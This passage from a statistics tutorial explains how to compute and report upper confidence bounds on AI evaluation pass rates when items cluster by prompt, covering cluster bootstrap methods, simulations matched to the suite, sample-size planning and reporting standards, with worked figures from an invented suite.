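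*The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters*, however, proves that a version of the test without the standard error can be valid with few clusters if each cluster is large. But MacKinnon and colleagues note that the result requires similar clusters and limited dependence within each one. A suite is unlikely to meet the second condition if any two items on a prompt have the same correlation, no matter how many items there are.

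### A simulation matched to the suite

Published simulations rarely match an evaluator's own suite, so MacKinnon recommends a "targeted Monte Carlo experiment", which keeps the real clusters and generates new outcomes for them. He generates these from normally distributed cluster effects. The version below adapts his method to use a beta-binomial model, which suits counts of passes.

For a true rate θ and intraclass correlation ρ, the beta distribution of prompt-level rates has parameters

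a = θ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With θ = 10% and ρ = 0.38, these are about 0.16 and 1.47. The simulation then has six steps:

1. Draw twelve prompt-level rates from the beta distribution.
2. For each prompt, draw ten items that pass with that probability.
3. Compute the 95% upper bound by every method under consideration.
4. For each method, record whether the bound is at or above θ.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The share of successes is the method's estimated coverage.
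6. Repeat the whole exercise for other correlations, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. At ρ = 0, give every prompt the rate θ.

The last step is essential because the estimate of 0.38 depends almost entirely on prompt 9. A method with good coverage only at that value is therefore not safe to use.

The evaluator should also vary the true rate, θ. If the claim is that the rate is below 15%, the most informative value is θ = 15%, because the share of simulated bounds below 15% is then the chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the threshold.

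The beta distribution is an assumption, so at least one run should use a different distribution. The earlier population with a rare kind of prompt is a good choice.

Simulated suites with no passes must stay in the count. Dropping them would hide the most serious failure of a pure bootstrap, which is that it gives these suites a bound of zero. At ρ = 0.38, about 1% of suites have no passes when θ = 10%, and 41% have none when θ = 2%.

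An estimated rate becomes more precise with more repetitions. Cameron and colleagues give the standard error of a rate a estimated from R repetitions as √(a(1 − a)/(R − 1)). At 95% coverage, this is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.2 with 10,000. They used only 399 bootstrap draws within each repetition, because the error from few draws tends to cancel out over many repetitions. Prepivoting requires more draws because it often uses levels above 98%.

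MacKinnon suggests deciding in advance how much error is acceptable, for example a rejection rate between 4.5% and 5.5% for a 5% test. For a bound on a dangerous capability, an evaluator might accept any coverage above 94.5%. The evaluator should also choose the method by its simulated coverage before looking at the bounds for the real suite, so that they can't pick whichever method gives the lowest bound.

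Placebo checks are useful for comparisons. Suppose an evaluator runs the same twelve prompts with and without a safety policy. Swapping the two labels at random within each prompt creates datasets in which the policy has no average effect, but the results are otherwise real. A good 5% test should find a difference in about 5% of them. With twelve prompts, there are only 4,096 ways to swap the labels, so the evaluator can follow MacKinnon's advice and try them all.

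### Choosing a method

The table below combines these checks with the results of earlier sections. Its boundaries are rough, and a matched simulation can overrule them.

| Suite | Method for an upper bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No passes | Exact bound on prompts | Resampling gives a bound of zero |
| One item per prompt, some passes | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% | The items are independent |
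| Fewer than about 6 prompts | Results for each prompt, or a correlation taken from earlier models | The suite hardly shows how much prompts differ |
| About 6 to 35 prompts, with most passes on one or two | The higher of the adjusted Wilson and weighted bootstrap bounds | Both allow for skew |
| About 6 to 35 prompts, with passes spread widely | Jackknife with t, checked with the wild cluster bootstrap | There is little skew, and t allows for an imprecise standard error |
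| About 35 to a few hundred prompts, with low or uneven pass rates | Prepivoted bootstrap of whole prompts, preferably weighted | Skew still matters, and most resamples include the rare prompts |
| Many hundreds of prompts | Clustered standard error | Further corrections are usually small |

A standard approximation shows where prepivoting is worth the trouble. If γ is the skewness of the prompt-level pass rates, an ordinary clustered 95% upper bound from k prompts has coverage of about

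95% − 11γ/√k percentage points.

For the invented suite's mix of prompts, γ is about 2.5. The approximation gives 91% coverage with 50 prompts, 92% with 100 and nearly 94% with 400. Prepivoting can remove much of this error, so it helps more at 50 prompts than at 400.

With twelve prompts, the approximation gives 87%, far above the exact figure of 71%, because so many suites of that size lack the rare kind of prompt. Prepivoting cannot fix this. With 50 prompts in the same proportions, only about 1% of resamples lack the rare kind, and the main drawback of prepivoting is then the work of programming it, checking it and explaining it to readers.

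In a crossed design, where every prompt is paired with every attack method, the two-way standard error is the square root of the variance from clustering by prompt plus the variance from clustering by attack, minus the part that both include. This standard error can be far too small by chance, or even undefined, so MacKinnon recommends also computing the two one-way standard errors and using the largest of the three.

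### What extra data buys

If the bound is too high to support the claim, the evaluator can collect more data, using the variance formula to estimate how much each way of doing so would lower the bound. The bounds in the table use the clustered standard error and a t critical value. They assume that the pass rate stays at 10% and that prompts continue to differ as much as they do in the invented suite.

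| Prompts | Items per prompt | Total items | Standard error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 5.8 points | 20.4% |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 5.6 points | 20.0% |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 4.4 points | 17.5% |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 4.1 points | 17.0% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 2.8 points | 14.6% |

Doubling the items on each prompt cuts the variance by about 7%, while doubling the prompts halves it. Spreading the same 120 items over 24 prompts reduces the variance more than adding 120 items to the original 12 prompts.

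New prompts cost more than new items, so the best balance depends on the price of each. If a prompt costs c times as much as an item, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of items per prompt is

m = √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²),

where σ_w² is the variance within prompts and σ_b² the variance between them. Their ratio in the invented suite is about 1.7. If a prompt costs 25 times as much as an item, the best number is about seven per prompt. Ten would be the best choice only if a prompt cost nearly 60 times as much.

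A developer can use the same variances to plan a test against a threshold. Suppose the developer expects a true rate of 10% and wants the upper bound to be below 15%. With ten items per prompt, this takes about 45 prompts if the observed rate is exactly 10%. But the observed rate will be above 10% about half the time, so the developer needs about 100 prompts for an 80% chance of getting the bound below 15%.

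### What to report

Since few published results give readers enough detail to check an error bar, a fuller report would be a considerable improvement. MacKinnon and colleagues regard the number of clusters as even more important than the number of observations. They also ask for the median and maximum cluster size, or the full distribution when there are few clusters. For an AI evaluation, a report should state:

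- the number of prompts, the number of items on each and the number of attempts at each item
- the passes on each prompt, or at least the pass rate with the most influential prompt left out
- the population of prompts that the claim covers, and how the evaluator chose the prompts
- the unit that the method resampled or clustered by
- the method, including any correlation or prior taken from outside the suite
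- the confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided
- the bounds from other methods, and the simulated coverage if the evaluator measured it.

Most of this fits into a few sentences. Here is an invented example of the kind of sentence that appears in system cards, using the results of the invented suite:

> The model solved 10% of the 120 tasks (95% CI 5–16%), below our threshold of 20%.

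A more informative version would be:

> The model passed 12 of 120 items (10%). The items came from 12 prompts, with ten different items on each and one attempt per item. For new prompts written to the same plan, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 25%, above our threshold of 20%. We used a Wilson bound adjusted for correlation between items that share a prompt. A cluster jackknife gave an upper bound of 20.4%. Seven of the 12 passes came from one prompt, and without it the pass rate would be 4.5%.

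The two versions describe the same data but reach opposite conclusions about the threshold. The first uses an interval calculated as if all 120 items were independent, which a reader can't tell from it.

If the first version had also mentioned the twelve prompts, a reader could have checked its conclusion at both extremes of correlation within prompts. The upper bound is 14.5% with no correlation and about 26% with perfect correlation, where the standard error is 8.7 points. The 20% threshold lies between these bounds, so the reader would know to ask for the passes on each prompt before accepting the claim.
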